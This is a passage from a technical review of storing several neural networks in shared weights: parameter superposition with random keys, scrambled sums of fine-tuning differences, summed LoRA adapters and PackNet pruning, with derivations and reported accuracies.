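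This example is also an extrapolation, since the largest model in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments had half a billion parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) offers indirect evidence from larger models. Li tested 93 models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on facts of varying obscurity. The share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Newer models answered no more of the questions correctly than older ones of the same size, so better training methods do not seem to have reduced the number of parameters needed to store a fact.

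### Skills and computation

The number of facts a model stores per parameter is a poor guide to how well it can use them. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes a model with 1.4 billion parameters that sends its input through the same layers up to four times. On a set of olympiad problems, it scored 2.2% with one pass and 71.6% with four, using identical weights. The comparison exaggerates the benefit of looping because the model was trained for four passes, but it shows how much performance can vary even when the stored information is the same.

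*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) compares a 24-layer model of one billion parameters with smaller models that repeat their layers to use the same amount of computation. The smaller models were worse at recalling facts, as their size would suggest, but better than the large one on simple tasks that test only reasoning.

The number of bits needed to teach a skill also depends on the training method. Tan and colleagues taught the same model three-digit addition once with worked answers and once with reinforcement learning. At equal accuracy, the model trained on worked answers had stored about three times as much information about the particular examples.

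A new behaviour can take very few bits if the host already has the necessary skills. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) changed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion parameters, by training only 13 numbers that adjust its weights along fixed directions. These numbers take up 208 bits. Training them with reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 76% to 91%, while training them on worked answers raised it to 83%. An update this small can hardly contain a method for solving such problems, so most of the skill must already have been in the original weights.

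In that experiment, the new behaviour replaced the old one. A network that kept both would also need a selector, which the 208 bits do not include. Even so, a packed model that mostly redirects its host's skills could need far less room than the 100 megabits in the example. One that needs computation the host does not perform could need more room than its facts alone would take up, and the extra amount cannot be calculated from bits per parameter.

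## Storing networks on top of each other with random keys

A network with about a thousand neurons per layer can hold dozens of simple image classifiers as a sum of their weights, with a small loss of accuracy. Cheung and colleagues call this method parameter superposition. Each model's weights are scrambled with its own random key before they are added together. Applying the same key again unscrambles that model, while the others stay scrambled and largely cancel out. In this section, capacity means the number of models a network can hold at a given accuracy.

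### Storing and retrieving a model

A layer multiplies its input *x*, a list of *M* numbers, by a table of weights, or matrix, *W*. Suppose that *K* models each need their own matrix for this layer. Simply adding the matrices would not work, because nothing in the sum would distinguish one model from another. Cheung and colleagues therefore give each model a key *C*, a matrix that rotates a list of *M* numbers without changing its length. The method works as follows:

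1. To store the models, multiply each weight matrix by the inverse of its key, which is the opposite rotation, and add up the results: *W* = Σᵢ *W*ᵢ*C*ᵢ⁻¹.
2. To retrieve model *k*, multiply the sum by that model's key. In *WC*ₖ, the key cancels its own inverse and leaves *W*ₖ. Every other model leaves a term *W*ᵢ*C*ᵢ⁻¹*C*ₖ, which is still randomly rotated and acts as noise.
3. To run model *k*, apply the key to the input instead of the weights. The output is the same, because (*WC*ₖ)*x* = *W*(*C*ₖ*x*), and the shared weights stay as they are when the user switches models.

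The simplest keys are lists of random signs. Suppose a neuron has four inputs. Model A has the weights (1, 4, 2, 2) and the key (+1, −1, +1, −1), so its scrambled weights are (1, −4, 2, −2). Model B has the weights (2, 1, 3, 1) and the key (+1, +1, −1, −1), which gives (2, 1, −3, −1). The neuron stores only the sum, (3, −3, −1, −3).

If all four inputs are 1, model A should output 9 and model B should output 7. Multiplying the inputs by A's key and then by the stored weights gives 3 + 3 − 1 + 3 = 8. B's key gives 3 − 3 + 1 + 3 = 4. Without keys, the summed weights would give 16 for both models. The errors of 1 and 3 are large because the example has only four inputs. With thousands of inputs, the random signs cancel much more completely.

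In a full network, each layer has its own key for each model. Many image networks slide a small set of weights across the picture. In these networks, Cheung and colleagues apply the key to the weights, which are fewer than the pixels. They argue that superposition works because natural images and sounds vary in far fewer ways than their number of inputs would allow. Each model then needs only a small part of the input space, and random rotations can move these parts away from each other.

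Researchers used random vectors to keep summed items apart before this method existed. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues, 2021) traces the ideas to the late 1980s and early 1990s, when researchers faced a problem called the "superposition catastrophe". If a network represents "a with b" and "b with c" by activating a, b and c together, it loses the information about which item went with which. The remedy is binding, an operation that combines two vectors so that the pairing is preserved when other pairs are added to the sum. A key in parameter superposition similarly binds a set of weights to a task.

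### Types of key

Cheung and colleagues compare four types of key. The table shows how many numbers each additional model needs in a layer with *M* inputs, and in a layer with 2,048 inputs and 2,048 outputs. A separate copy of that layer would need about 4.2 million.

| Key | Effect on the inputs | Numbers per additional model | With 2,048 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Mixes all the inputs | *M*² | 4,194,304 |
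| Complex | Turns each input by its own random angle | *M* | 2,048 |
| Powers of one complex key | For model *k*, turns each input by *k* times a fixed angle | 1 | 1 |
| Binary | Keeps or flips the sign of each input | *M* | 2,048 |

Complex keys use complex numbers, which represent points on a plane and so can be turned by an angle. Each complex weight has two parts, which doubles the size of the shared weights. Binary keys work with ordinary weights and need only one bit per input, or 256 bytes in this example, compared with half a megabyte for a mask with one bit per weight. A program could also regenerate any random key from a short seed, so a rotation would not have to be stored, but it would still require the extra multiplications.

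In networks with 256 neurons per layer, rotation keys preserved accuracy best, followed by complex keys and then binary ones. Cheung and colleagues found little difference between binary and complex keys in networks with about 2,000 neurons per layer, and they used binary keys for most of their experiments. Wen, Rios and colleagues (2020) later found that binary keys did better than complex ones in their tests, reported in *Beneficial Perturbation Network for designing general adaptive artificial intelligence systems*, but Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) chose rotations as the best-performing type in *Supermasks in Superposition*. A random reordering of the inputs, which is a special case of a rotation, can also serve as a key.

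### How much noise the other models add

The amount of noise depends mainly on the number of models and the number of inputs. Consider one neuron with *M* inputs and binary keys. While the network runs model *k*, another model with weights *w* adds this to the neuron's output:

*b*₁*w*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*_M*w*_M*x*_M

Each *b* is the product of two independent random signs, one from each model's key, so it is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Every term therefore averages zero over all possible keys, and so does the noise.

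The variance, which is the average of the squared noise, measures how far the noise typically strays from zero. Squaring the sum produces two kinds of product. A term multiplied by itself contains *b*², which is always 1, so it contributes *w*²*x*² for that input. Two different terms multiplied together contain the product of two independent signs, which averages zero. The variance is therefore exactly

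*w*₁²*x*₁² + *w*₂²*x*₂² + … + *w*_M²*x*_M²

If these contributions are spread evenly over the inputs, the sum is about ‖*w*‖²‖*x*‖²/*M*. Here, ‖*w*‖ is the length of the weight vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and ‖*x*‖ is the length of the input. The other *K* − 1 models have independent keys, so their variances add up. If their weight vectors are equally long, the total is

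variance ≈ (*K* − 1)/*M* · ‖*w*‖²‖*x*‖²

The typical size of the noise is the square root of this. With 50 models, that is √(49/2,048), or about 0.15‖*w*‖‖*x*‖, in a layer with 2,048 inputs, and about 0.62‖*w*‖‖*x*‖ in a layer with 128.

The product ‖*w*‖‖*x*‖ is the neuron's largest possible output, produced when its weights and input point in the same direction. If a neuron's correct output is half this maximum, it is about three times as large as the noise with 2,048 inputs, but smaller than the noise with 128. Noise matters more for the many neurons that respond more weakly. A host with a single packed model would have noise of about 0.02 of the maximum with 2,048 inputs and 0.09 with 128. The host would not need a key, because in their proofs Cheung and colleagues add a keyed model to weights that have none. Anyone who ran that network normally would get the host's output plus a little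 noise.

The noise estimate depends on the assumption that contributions are evenly spread. If the large weights and large inputs were concentrated in the same 200 of the 2,048 positions, the noise from 49 other models would rise from 0.15 to about 0.5. Rotation keys avoid this because they mix all the inputs, giving a variance of ‖*w*‖²‖*x*‖²/*M* for any weights and any input. Cheung and colleagues also give a lower estimate for binary keys, and this estimate falls further when the weights and the input are poorly aligned. It holds only if the products *wx* all have about the same size and sign, so it understates the noise in a neuron whose positive and negative contributions cancel.

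*Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017) reports a similar dependence on size for sums of random vectors. When a sum contains many items, the accuracy of retrieving one depends on the ratio of dimensions to items. The information a sum can hold grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, up to about 0.5 bits per dimension. That figure is for vectors that stand for symbols, not for network weights, but the noise formula for weights contains the same ratio of dimensions to items. Storing twice as many models with the same noise therefore takes twice as many inputs, which means four times as many weights in a layer with equal numbers of inputs and outputs.

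### Why training one model barely changes the others

Cheung and colleagues train each model in turn inside the shared weights, rather than training the models separately and then adding them up. Each training step therefore changes weights that all the models use. The keys also limit the damage from these changes.

Suppose a training step would change model *k*'s weights by *g* if that model were stored alone. The step changes the shared weights by almost exactly *g* scrambled with *k*'s key. Running model *k* applies the key again, which recovers the full change because each sign multiplied by itself is 1. When any other model runs, the change is still multiplied by random signs. By the same calculation as before, it alters that model's output by about 1/√*M* of the greatest possible amount, or 1/45 with 2,048 inputs and 1/11 with 128.

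Without keys, the damage can be close to the maximum. A training step changes a neuron's weights in proportion to its input, so it most affects the neuron's response to similar inputs, including those from other tasks. Keys made of random signs break the alignment between inputs from different tasks.

Small disturbances still build up. If 49 later tasks change the weights by similar amounts, the combined disturbance is typically √49, or seven, times that of one task. This should affect the oldest models most, because nothing corrects the noise that later models add after a model's training ends. Noise from earlier models is already present when training starts, so the new model can learn to compensate for it.

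### The original experiments

Cheung and colleagues tested keys mainly on the 50 shuffled-digit tasks that had caused catastrophic forgetting in an ordinary network. Their networks had two hidden layers (layers between the input and output), each with 128 to 2,048 neurons. Each task got 1,000 training steps and a new key. Accuracy over the last ten tasks averaged 97.6% with binary keys, 97.4% with complex keys and 97.2% with powers of a single key, compared with 61.8% for the ordinary network. Keys roughly matched the best alternatives, two earlier methods that slow down changes to the weights that matter most for old tasks. Those methods had reached 97.0% and 97.2% in previously published tests.

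The average of 97.6% covers only ten of the 50 tasks, and these should have suffered the least interference. The graphs for the early tasks show a larger effect of network size. With 2,048 neurons per layer, Cheung and colleagues describe accuracy on the first task as "virtually unchanged" after training on the other 49. But Wen and colleagues read the same graphs as showing a fall from 96% to about 90% with 2,048 neurons and from 95% to 50% with 128.

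Widening the hidden layers reduces noise only in the layers that receive their input from hidden neurons. The first layer always has 784 inputs, one for each pixel of the image, so with 50 models the formula gives a noise of 0.25 there, however wide the hidden layers are.

The tasks are also easy. They all use the same ten digits, and shuffling the pixels does not make the digits harder for this type of network, which does not use information about which pixels are neighbours. A good result on these tasks does not show that 50 demanding models could share the same weights.

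In a second test, Cheung and colleagues trained ResNet-18 to sort colour photographs into ten classes, and then trained it on four more sets of ten classes, for 20,000 steps each. With binary keys, the network kept almost all of its accuracy on the first set. An ordinary network lost most of its accuracy, but this was a weak comparison because its outputs now stood for different classes. A network with a new output layer for each set lost less, but still much more than the one with keys. The test stored only five models and measured how much accuracy the first one kept.

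In a third test, the network was trained on pictures of clothing that slowly rotated, completing a full circle every 1,000 training steps. Changing the key every 100 steps, and reusing the same ten keys in each cycle, largely prevented forgetting. Cheung and colleagues then used a different key for each of the 1,000 steps in a cycle, which stored 1,000 models. The network was less accurate than with ten keys, but more accurate than an ordinary network. Interference probably explains only part of the decline, because each of the 1,000 models also received a hundredth as much training as each of the ten. Accuracy improved when the keys for neighbouring steps partly overlapped, which let the models share some of what they learned.

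Cheung and colleagues did not determine the maximum number of models that one set of weights can hold, but they expected it to depend on the network's design and the family of tasks.

### Where the capacity runs out

Wortsman and colleagues extended the shuffled-digit test to 250 tasks. They used rotation keys in two networks, a large one with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each and a small one with hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons. The table gives average accuracy in per cent and the typical noise the formula predicts for a layer with 1,024 inputs. The ordinary network had a new output layer for each task but no keys.

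| Tasks | Predicted noise, large network | Keys, large network | No keys, large network | Keys, small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 97.2 | 76.9 | 94.8 |
| 50 | 0.22 | 94.7 | 49.4 | 83.6 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 87.8 | 38.9 | 64.6 |
| 200 | 0.44 | 69.1 | 31.3 | 42.7 |
| 250 | 0.49 | 61.1 | 29.4 | 36.7 |

Separate networks of the larger size averaged about 96.7%. Sharing the weights therefore lowered accuracy by about two percentage points with 50 tasks, nine with 100 and more than 35 with 250. The decline was gradual because a classifier gives the right answer as long as the correct output is the largest, so modest noise changes few answers and stronger noise changes more.

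The large network had about seven times as many weights as the small one but held only about 2.3 to 2.4 times as many models at the same accuracy. The small network's accuracy was 83.6% with 50 tasks, and by interpolation the large network had the same accuracy with about 120. Their accuracy also matched at 64.6%, with 100 tasks in the small network and about 230 in the large one. The slower growth in capacity fits the noise formula, in which the number of models depends on the number of inputs. The increase may have been smaller than the difference in width because both networks had the same 784 inputs to their first layer.

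More closely related tasks gave a similar result. Wortsman and colleagues created 36 tasks by rotating the digits in steps of ten degrees. The larger network averaged 95.9% accuracy with keys, compared with 98.0% for separate networks and 48.7% for a network trained on the tasks in turn without keys.

An alternative is to learn the keys and stop changing the shared weights. In *BatchEnsemble* (2020), each model multiplies the shared weights by its own table of factors, which is generated from one factor for each input and one for each output. When Wortsman and colleagues tested this method, they trained the shared weights on the first task and then froze them. Average accuracy in the large network was 92.8% after ten tasks and 92.3% after 250. Random keys did better up to at least 50 tasks, but the learned factors were ahead at 100 tasks. Freezing the weights prevents later models from damaging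 earlier ones, but it gives each new model less freedom to differ from the first.

Wen and colleagues tested keys on eight more varied tasks, including recognizing flowers, birds, cars, aircraft and house numbers. They started with AlexNet, an older image network already trained on ImageNet, and gave each task its own output layer. After all eight tasks, binary keys averaged 54.8% accuracy, from 28.1% for car models to 83.7% for house numbers. Apart from Wen and colleagues' own method, the best alternative they tested averaged 54.5%. They did not report results for eight separate networks, so it is unclear how much of the low accuracy came from sharing weights and how much from the difficulty of the tasks.

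To try to repair the interference, they also added a small trained correction to each neuron's input for each task, on top of the binary keys. This raised the average to 58.9%. In a series of 100 shuffled-digit tasks, using a network with only 128 neurons per hidden layer, the corrections improved average accuracy by about 30% in relative terms. Each correction stays fixed while the network learns the next task, so it can move a damaged model's outputs back towards the right answers.

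Wen and colleagues attribute the decline with more tasks to keys that "start to overlap more". More precisely, the typical overlap between any two random keys stays the same, but each new model adds another key that overlaps with the others. Choosing the keys more carefully would help only up to a point, because at most *M* keys can have no overlap with each other.

### Transformers and later variants

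The early experiments used image networks, while current language models are transformers, networks built around attention layers. *SuperFormer* (Zeman, Pucer and colleagues, 2023) extended superposition to transformers that learned a series of text classification tasks. It compared this version with the original key method and several other ways to prevent forgetting.

SuperFormer had the best average results on two measures of classification. Its average gain was 0.7% on AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, and 0.9% on a measure based on the trade-off between finding all the positive examples and raising false alarms. SuperFormer also cut total training time by a factor of 5.4 to 8.5 compared with methods that performed about as well, and it needed very little extra memory. These gains are relative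 to other methods for learning tasks in sequence, so they do not measure how much performance is lost by sharing weights instead of training a separate transformer for each task. Classifying text is also a much narrower task than generating it.

Other researchers have applied keys to the changes made by fine-tuning instead of to whole networks. *RanDeS* (2025), for example, flips the signs of these changes at random before adding them up.

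The most recent variant uses no keys. Watanabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models*, used seven image models with the same design but trained on different collections of pictures and captions. For each of eight classification tasks, they trained a separate set of LoRA matrices for each model, added the seven sets together, and applied the sum to every model. Accuracy averaged 90.1%, compared with 90.3% when each model used only its own LoRA matrices and 59.9% with none.

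Each model responded almost entirely to its own part of the sum. When Watanabe and colleagues left that part out, average accuracy was again 59.9%, so the other six sets neither helped nor harmed much. The sets were also nearly at right angles to each other, with an average overlap of 0.0013, compared with 0.42 for two sets trained for the same model and task from different random starting points. The low overlap cannot be the whole explanation, since a single set of LoRA matrices trained on all seven models together also worked well, with an average accuracy of 89.3%.

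Here, each model's original weights act as the selector. This method saves less space than parameter superposition because the owner must still store all seven original models and shares only the additions. Watanabe and colleagues also do not establish how many sets a sum can hold. Interference too weak to notice with seven sets could build up as more are added.

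## Adding fine-tuned models together and recovering each one

Twenty image classifiers fine-tuned from the same base model can share one set of summed weights and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy on average. The owner subtracts the base model's weights from those of each fine-tuned model, adds up the differences, and can later recover any one model from the sum. Cheung and colleagues trained each model inside the shared weights, whereas here the owner trains the models separately and combines them afterwards. Capacity again means the number of models that fit at a given accuracy.

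### Plain addition

If *θ*₀ stands for the weights of the base and *θ*ᵢ for those of fine-tuned model *i*, the fine-tuning difference is Δᵢ = *θ*ᵢ − *θ*₀. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, added several differences to the base:

*θ*₀ + *λ*(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T)

Here, *T* is the number of models and *λ* is a scaling factor, which they chose by testing on held-out data. They fine-tuned CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions, on eight tasks, such as recognising handwritten digits, traffic signs and types of car. Adding two differences preserved 98.9% of the separate models' accuracy on average, and the best model with all eight preserved 91.2%. The combined model handles every task, so it needs no selector apart from the list of possible labels, but the individual models can no longer be recovered from it.

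Ilharco and colleagues suggested that addition works because the weight changes for different tasks are nearly at right angles. They measured this by cosine similarity, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for changes at right angles. Language models show the same pattern. McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, measured a similarity of 0.06 to 0.10 between the changes in two versions of Qwen3-8B trained on easier and harder tasks from one benchmark. *ACLArena* (2026) reports at most 0.004 between the changes from four separate stages of reinforcement learning on a model of the same design.

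Low cosine similarity does not guarantee that addition will work well. *No Task Left Behind* (Marczak, Magistri and colleagues, 2025) found no clear correlation between a task's cosine similarity to the sum and the accuracy it gained from plain addition. A better predictor was how much of the task's difference lay in the sum's main directions, those in which the sum changes a layer most. Tasks that shared main directions with other tasks gained more, so overlap can help as well as harm.

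Two weight differences can respond to the same inputs and still be at right angles if they change the outputs in different directions. *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging* (Xia, 2026) compared the 16 main input directions of eight CLIP differences. Their overlap averaged 0.179 on a scale from 0 to 1, while random directions in a layer with 768 inputs would average about 0.02. The eight differences therefore act on many of the same inputs, and each can disturb the others' tasks.

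### Scrambling the differences

In *RanDeS*, Zhou, Gokaslan and colleagues scramble each difference before adding it, so that they can recover the models individually. The method works as follows:

1. Subtract the base from each fine-tuned model.
2. Shuffle the layers of each difference at random. These networks repeat the same block of layers many times, so layers of the same type have the same size and can trade places.
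3. Flip the signs of randomly chosen columns in each layer. A column holds all the weights that multiply one input, so this is the same kind of key as Cheung and colleagues' random signs.
4. Add up the scrambled differences and store the sum next to the base.
5. To run model *i*, undo its own flips and shuffle on the sum, multiply by *λ*, and add the result to the base.

If *S*ᵢ stands for the scrambling of model *i* and *S*ᵢ⁻¹ for undoing it, the recovered weights are

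*θ*₀ + *λ*Δᵢ + *λ* Σ *S*ᵢ⁻¹*S*ⱼΔⱼ

where the sum runs over every model *j* other than *i*. The first two terms give exactly model *i* when *λ* is 1. The third is the leftover from the other models, which stay scrambled because each has its own random shuffle and signs. Its squared length is

*λ*²(Σ ‖Δⱼ‖² + 2 Σ ‖Δₗ‖‖Δⱼ‖ cos(*l*, *j*))

The first sum covers all the unwanted models, and the second covers every pair of them. The term cos(*l*, *j*) is the cosine similarity of a pair's differences after scrambling. Zhou and colleagues write that interference is "negatively correlated" with cosine similarity, but in their equation the leftover gets longer as the similarity rises. Scrambling the differences therefore shortens the leftover by bringing their similarity close to zero.

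For example, suppose eight models have differences of length 1, and *λ* is 1. Seven differences are left over, and they form 21 pairs. If every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.1, the leftover's length is √(7 + 42 × 0.1), or about 3.3. Scrambling lowers the similarity to about zero and the length to √7, or about 2.6. The length cannot go much lower, because shuffling and flipping signs do not change the length of an individual difference.

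The leftover is therefore still much longer than the difference the owner wants, and the modest reduction in length cannot explain most of the benefit. The leftover's effect on the inputs matters more. As *Unraveling LoRA Interference* (2025) explains for small added matrices, the amount one task's change disturbs another task is given by the product of that change and the other task's inputs. Without scrambling, the leftover responds strongly to input directions that the wanted model also uses. Random signs turn these main directions into nearly random ones, so the contributions of the different inputs largely cancel, as in the noise formula for random keys. Shuffling also moves each layer's change to a depth where the inputs have a different meaning.

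An experiment by Ilharco and colleagues supports this explanation. When they subtracted each task's difference from a small CLIP model, average accuracy on those tasks fell from 48.3% to 24.0%. When they used random changes of the same size in each layer, accuracy fell only to 45.7%. A network can evidently tolerate a large change to its weights if the change has no particular relation to its inputs.

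Scrambling also allows a larger *λ*. In plain addition, a small *λ* limits the interference but also weakens the difference that the task needs. Zhou and colleagues found that the best value of *λ* rose when they added shuffling and sign flips. When they multiplied the columns by random numbers from a bell curve instead of random signs, accuracy was much lower, which they attribute to the change in the columns' size.

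### Accuracy and storage

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on two sizes of CLIP and on two small language models, Google's Flan-T5 and OpenAI's GPT-2. The table gives average scores as percentages and storage in gigabytes.

| Models | Separate | Scrambled sum | Plain addition | Storage, separate | Storage, scrambled sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 small CLIP | 90.3 | 89.9 | 69.8 | 2.84 | 0.89 |
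| 8 Flan-T5 | 86.4 | 86.4 | 79.6 | 9.52 | 2.38 |
| 7 GPT-2 | 82.0 | 76.6 | 70.0 | 3.49 | 1.00 |
| 8 large CLIP | 94.4 | 94.3 | 84.0 | 10.53 | 2.87 |
| 14 large CLIP | 93.5 | 93.0 | 79.1 | 18.18 | 2.87 |
| 20 large CLIP | 94.2 | 93.5 | 73.8 | 25.84 | 2.87 |

The scrambled sum of eight Flan-T5 models performed as well as the separate models with a quarter of the storage. With the large CLIP model, the scrambled sum scored 0.1 points below the separate models when it held eight models and 0.7 points below when it held 20. Its storage stayed the same, so at 20 models it needed a ninth of what the separate models need. The test did not reach the limit of how many models the sum can hold. Plain addition got worse much faster, falling from 84.0% to 73.8% as the number of models grew.

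GPT-2 lost more than five points. Its largest loss was on judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, where accuracy fell from 80.4% to 61.0%. Zhou and colleagues do not explain the difference between the networks. One possible reason is that the GPT-2 models were trained at five times the learning rate of the small CLIP models. Ilharco and colleagues found that high learning rates harm added models more than separate ones. Sign flips alone did better than shuffling alone in the small CLIP model (89.6% against 81.3%) but worse in GPT-2 (71.3% against 76.7%).

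The owner has to store the base as well as the sum, so the method starts at twice the storage of a single model. Small CLIP needs only 1.58 times the storage because fine-tuning changed only the part that processes images, so the part that processes text needs no second copy. When the storage does double, the method saves space only from the third fine-tuned model onward, since two models stored separately would take the same space. Each further model adds only the random seed for its shuffle and signs. The owner can also add or remove a model without retraining the others.

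The user still has to name the task, and each switch requires rebuilding the weights, which took about 0.3 seconds for small CLIP and 0.7 seconds for large CLIP on a server processor. The rebuilt model runs at its normal speed.

Later methods reduce the initial storage needed. Du and Lin (2026), in *Dynamic Model Merging Made Slim*, split the differences into a shared part and a small part for each task, and keep only the strongest directions of both. On the eight small CLIP tasks, they reached 89.3% with 1.24 times the storage of one model and 89.8% with 1.4 times. They seem to count only the image-processing part, for which RanDeS needs twice the storage. Their method also requires the user to name the task.

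Xia's method needs neither a second copy nor a key. It removes from each difference whatever lies in the other tasks' main input directions. In a medium-sized CLIP model, this raised the average accuracy of eight added models from 75.2% to 89.5%. But on RoBERTa-large, a language model, the method did worse than plain addition, even though the tasks overlapped almost as much as in CLIP. Shared directions therefore don't always indicate conflict.

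### Low-rank adapters

Scrambling saves little storage if the differences are already small, as they are with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA adds a pair of small matrices, *A* and *B*, to a layer, which then uses *W* + *BA* in place of its original weight matrix *W*. The pair is called an adapter, and it can teach a model a task or change its general behavior.

The adapter's rank is the number of rows in *A*, which limits how many independent input patterns the change can respond to. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, *W* has 589,824 weights. An adapter of rank 16 has 16 × (768 + 768) = 24,576 weights, one twenty-fourth as many.

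Zhou and colleagues also applied RanDeS to eight LoRA adapters for Flan-T5. The average score was 84.4%, compared with 84.6% for separate adapters, but storage fell only from 1.25 to 1.20 gigabytes because the base model alone takes 1.19. The possible saving is also small for larger models. *UniCompress* (2026) describes four adapters of about 50 megabytes each for a base model of 8.9 gigabytes, so storing all four in the space of one would reduce the total by less than 2%.

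### One sum for seven base models

Watanabe and colleagues applied a sum of adapters to seven CLIP models. The sum needed no key and raised average accuracy from about 60% to 90%, almost as much as separate adapters did. Accuracy improved for all 56 combinations of model and task.

Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera (2026) point out in *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* that the exact sum does not save storage. Each adapter has rank 16, so the sum of seven can have a rank of up to 112. Stored as two thin matrices, the sum takes up as much space as seven separate adapters. A full matrix stays the same size however many adapters it contains, but in these models it would save space only with more than 24. The practical advantage is that one file works for all seven models.

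The difference in rank also affects the comparison with a single adapter trained on all seven models together. That adapter did slightly worse than the sum, but it had only rank 16. Kawamoto and colleagues made fairer comparisons by compressing the sum to rank 16, keeping only the strongest directions in each matrix, and by training a joint adapter of rank 112:

| Average accuracy (%) | Rank 16 | Rank 112 |
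|---|---|---|
| Sum of separately trained adapters | 89.55 | 90.06 |
| One adapter trained on all seven models | 89.34 | 91.63 |

The two approaches are about equal at rank 16, where the sum needs a seventh of the storage of separate adapters. Joint training is better at rank 112, although that result comes from a single training run. Compressing to rank 8 left 88.27%, and compressing to rank 4 left 82.66%. Rank 8 allows little more than one direction per model in each matrix, so most of an adapter's benefit seems to lie in very few directions.

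Each base model acts as the selector. Kawamoto and colleagues attribute this to an arbitrary choice inside attention layers. These layers compare two lists of numbers by multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. Reordering the entries or flipping their signs makes no difference if both lists change in the same way, so models that start training from different random weights can end up with different orders and signs. An adapter fits the arrangement of the model it was trained with, and its entries are effectively scrambled in any other model, so each model's arrangement works as a key without anyone having designed it.

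This theory predicts an average squared cosine similarity of 1.17 millionths between adapters for different models, and Kawamoto and colleagues measured 1.28 millionths. The theory assumes that the arrangements are independent, which may not be true of models derived from the same earlier model.

Adapters at right angles to each other may still affect each other's models. *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (2025) reports that even strictly orthogonal adapters did not combine cleanly in meaning. The accuracy tests measure the effect on each model more directly. An adapter from one other model raised or lowered accuracy by only 0.22 points on average, and using the whole sum lowered it by at most 1.7 points, for one model on texture recognition.

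This kind of selector chooses between base models, not tasks. A single network has only one base, so it still needs keys or some other selector to switch between the tasks stored on it.

The low overlap also makes it possible to check whether a sum contains a known adapter, by measuring the cosine similarity between the two. In Kawamoto and colleagues' tests, this perfectly separated sums that contained the adapter from sums that did not, even after compression to rank 16. It was much less reliable when the sum contained a different adapter trained for the same model and task. With a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, the test then detected only 52% of the sums that contained the known adapter. The test also cannot reveal an unknown adapter, because it requires a copy of the adapter being checked.

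## Pruning a trained network to make room for new tasks

Removing the least important weights from an image network can make room for three more classification tasks. In tests of PackNet, Mallya and Lazebnik's method, the shared network performed one to two and a half percentage points worse on each added task than a separate network trained for that task. PackNet assigns each weight to a single task and never changes it afterwards, so adding a task cannot disturb earlier ones, whereas it can with random keys or summed differences. The number of tasks depends on the network's remaining capacity, which in this section means the share of the weights that a new task can still train.

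### The procedure

A weight close to zero adds little to a neuron's sum, so a network can usually do without it. Mallya and Lazebnik started with VGG-16, an image network already trained on ImageNet, which has about 134 million weights below its output layer. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. In every layer, sort the weights by absolute size and set the smallest 50% or 75% to zero.
2. Retrain the remaining weights on the same task to recover the lost accuracy, then freeze them permanently.
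3. Add a new output layer and train the zeroed weights on the next task. The frozen weights stay switched on, so the new task can use them.
4. Prune the new task's own weights, retrain the ones that remain, and freeze them too.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each further task.

To run a task, the network uses that task's weights and those of all earlier tasks, and a mask switches off the rest. Even the first task needs a mask, because the weights of later tasks would otherwise affect its outputs. The masks take up little space because they only need to record which task first used each weight. This takes two bits per weight for four tasks and three bits for eight. With pruning and retraining, adding a task takes about 1.5 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

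PackNet also freezes the neurons' biases after the first round. Giving every task its own biases changed the error by no more than 0.1 points.

### The weight budget

If the owner prunes 75% at every step, the first task keeps 25% of the weights. The second trains the other 75% and keeps a quarter of them, or 18.8% of the network. In general, task *k* keeps 0.25 × 0.75^(*k*−1) of the weights and leaves 0.75^*k* free:

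| Task | Can train | Keeps | Uses when it runs | Leaves free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 75.0% | 18.8% | 43.8% | 56.3% |
| 3 | 56.3% | 14.1% | 57.8% | 42.2% |
| 4 | 42.2% | 10.5% | 68.4% | 31.6% |

The free weights never run out, but a tenth task could keep only 1.9% of the network. The owner can also give the first task a larger share. For example, if ImageNet keeps half of VGG-16's weights (67 million), the next three tasks keep about 17, 13 and 9 million.

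Pruning the added tasks more severely leaves more room for later ones. Mallya and Lazebnik removed half the weights of the ImageNet network, trained one new task on the free weights and then removed 90% of those, which left the task with 5% of the network. After retraining, the error had risen from 24.13% to 24.72% on birds and from 8.96% to 9.48% on flowers. It rose more on cars, from 15.75% to 17.84%. If every added task lost 90% of its weights, ten of them would leave 17% of the network free, compared with 3% if each lost only 75%. However, the experiment covered only the first added task, which has the most free weights available for training.

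### Accuracy on image tasks

The table gives the percentage of photographs that VGG-16 classified wrongly. The packed results are averages over all six orders in which the three tasks can be added.

| Task | New output layer only | Packed, ImageNet pruned by 50% | Packed, ImageNet pruned by 75% | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 28.42 | 29.33 | 30.87 | 28.42 |
| Birds | 36.76 | 25.72 | 24.95 | 22.57 |
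| Cars | 56.42 | 18.08 | 15.75 | 13.97 |
| Flowers | 20.50 | 10.09 | 9.75 | 8.65 |
| Storage (megabytes) | 562 | 595 | 595 | 2,173 |

With 75% pruning, PackNet did 1.1 to 2.4 points worse on the added tasks than separate networks. An earlier method, Learning without Forgetting, trains all the weights on the new task in a way meant to keep the network's old outputs unchanged. It raised the ImageNet error to 39.23% and also did worse than PackNet on the three new tasks.

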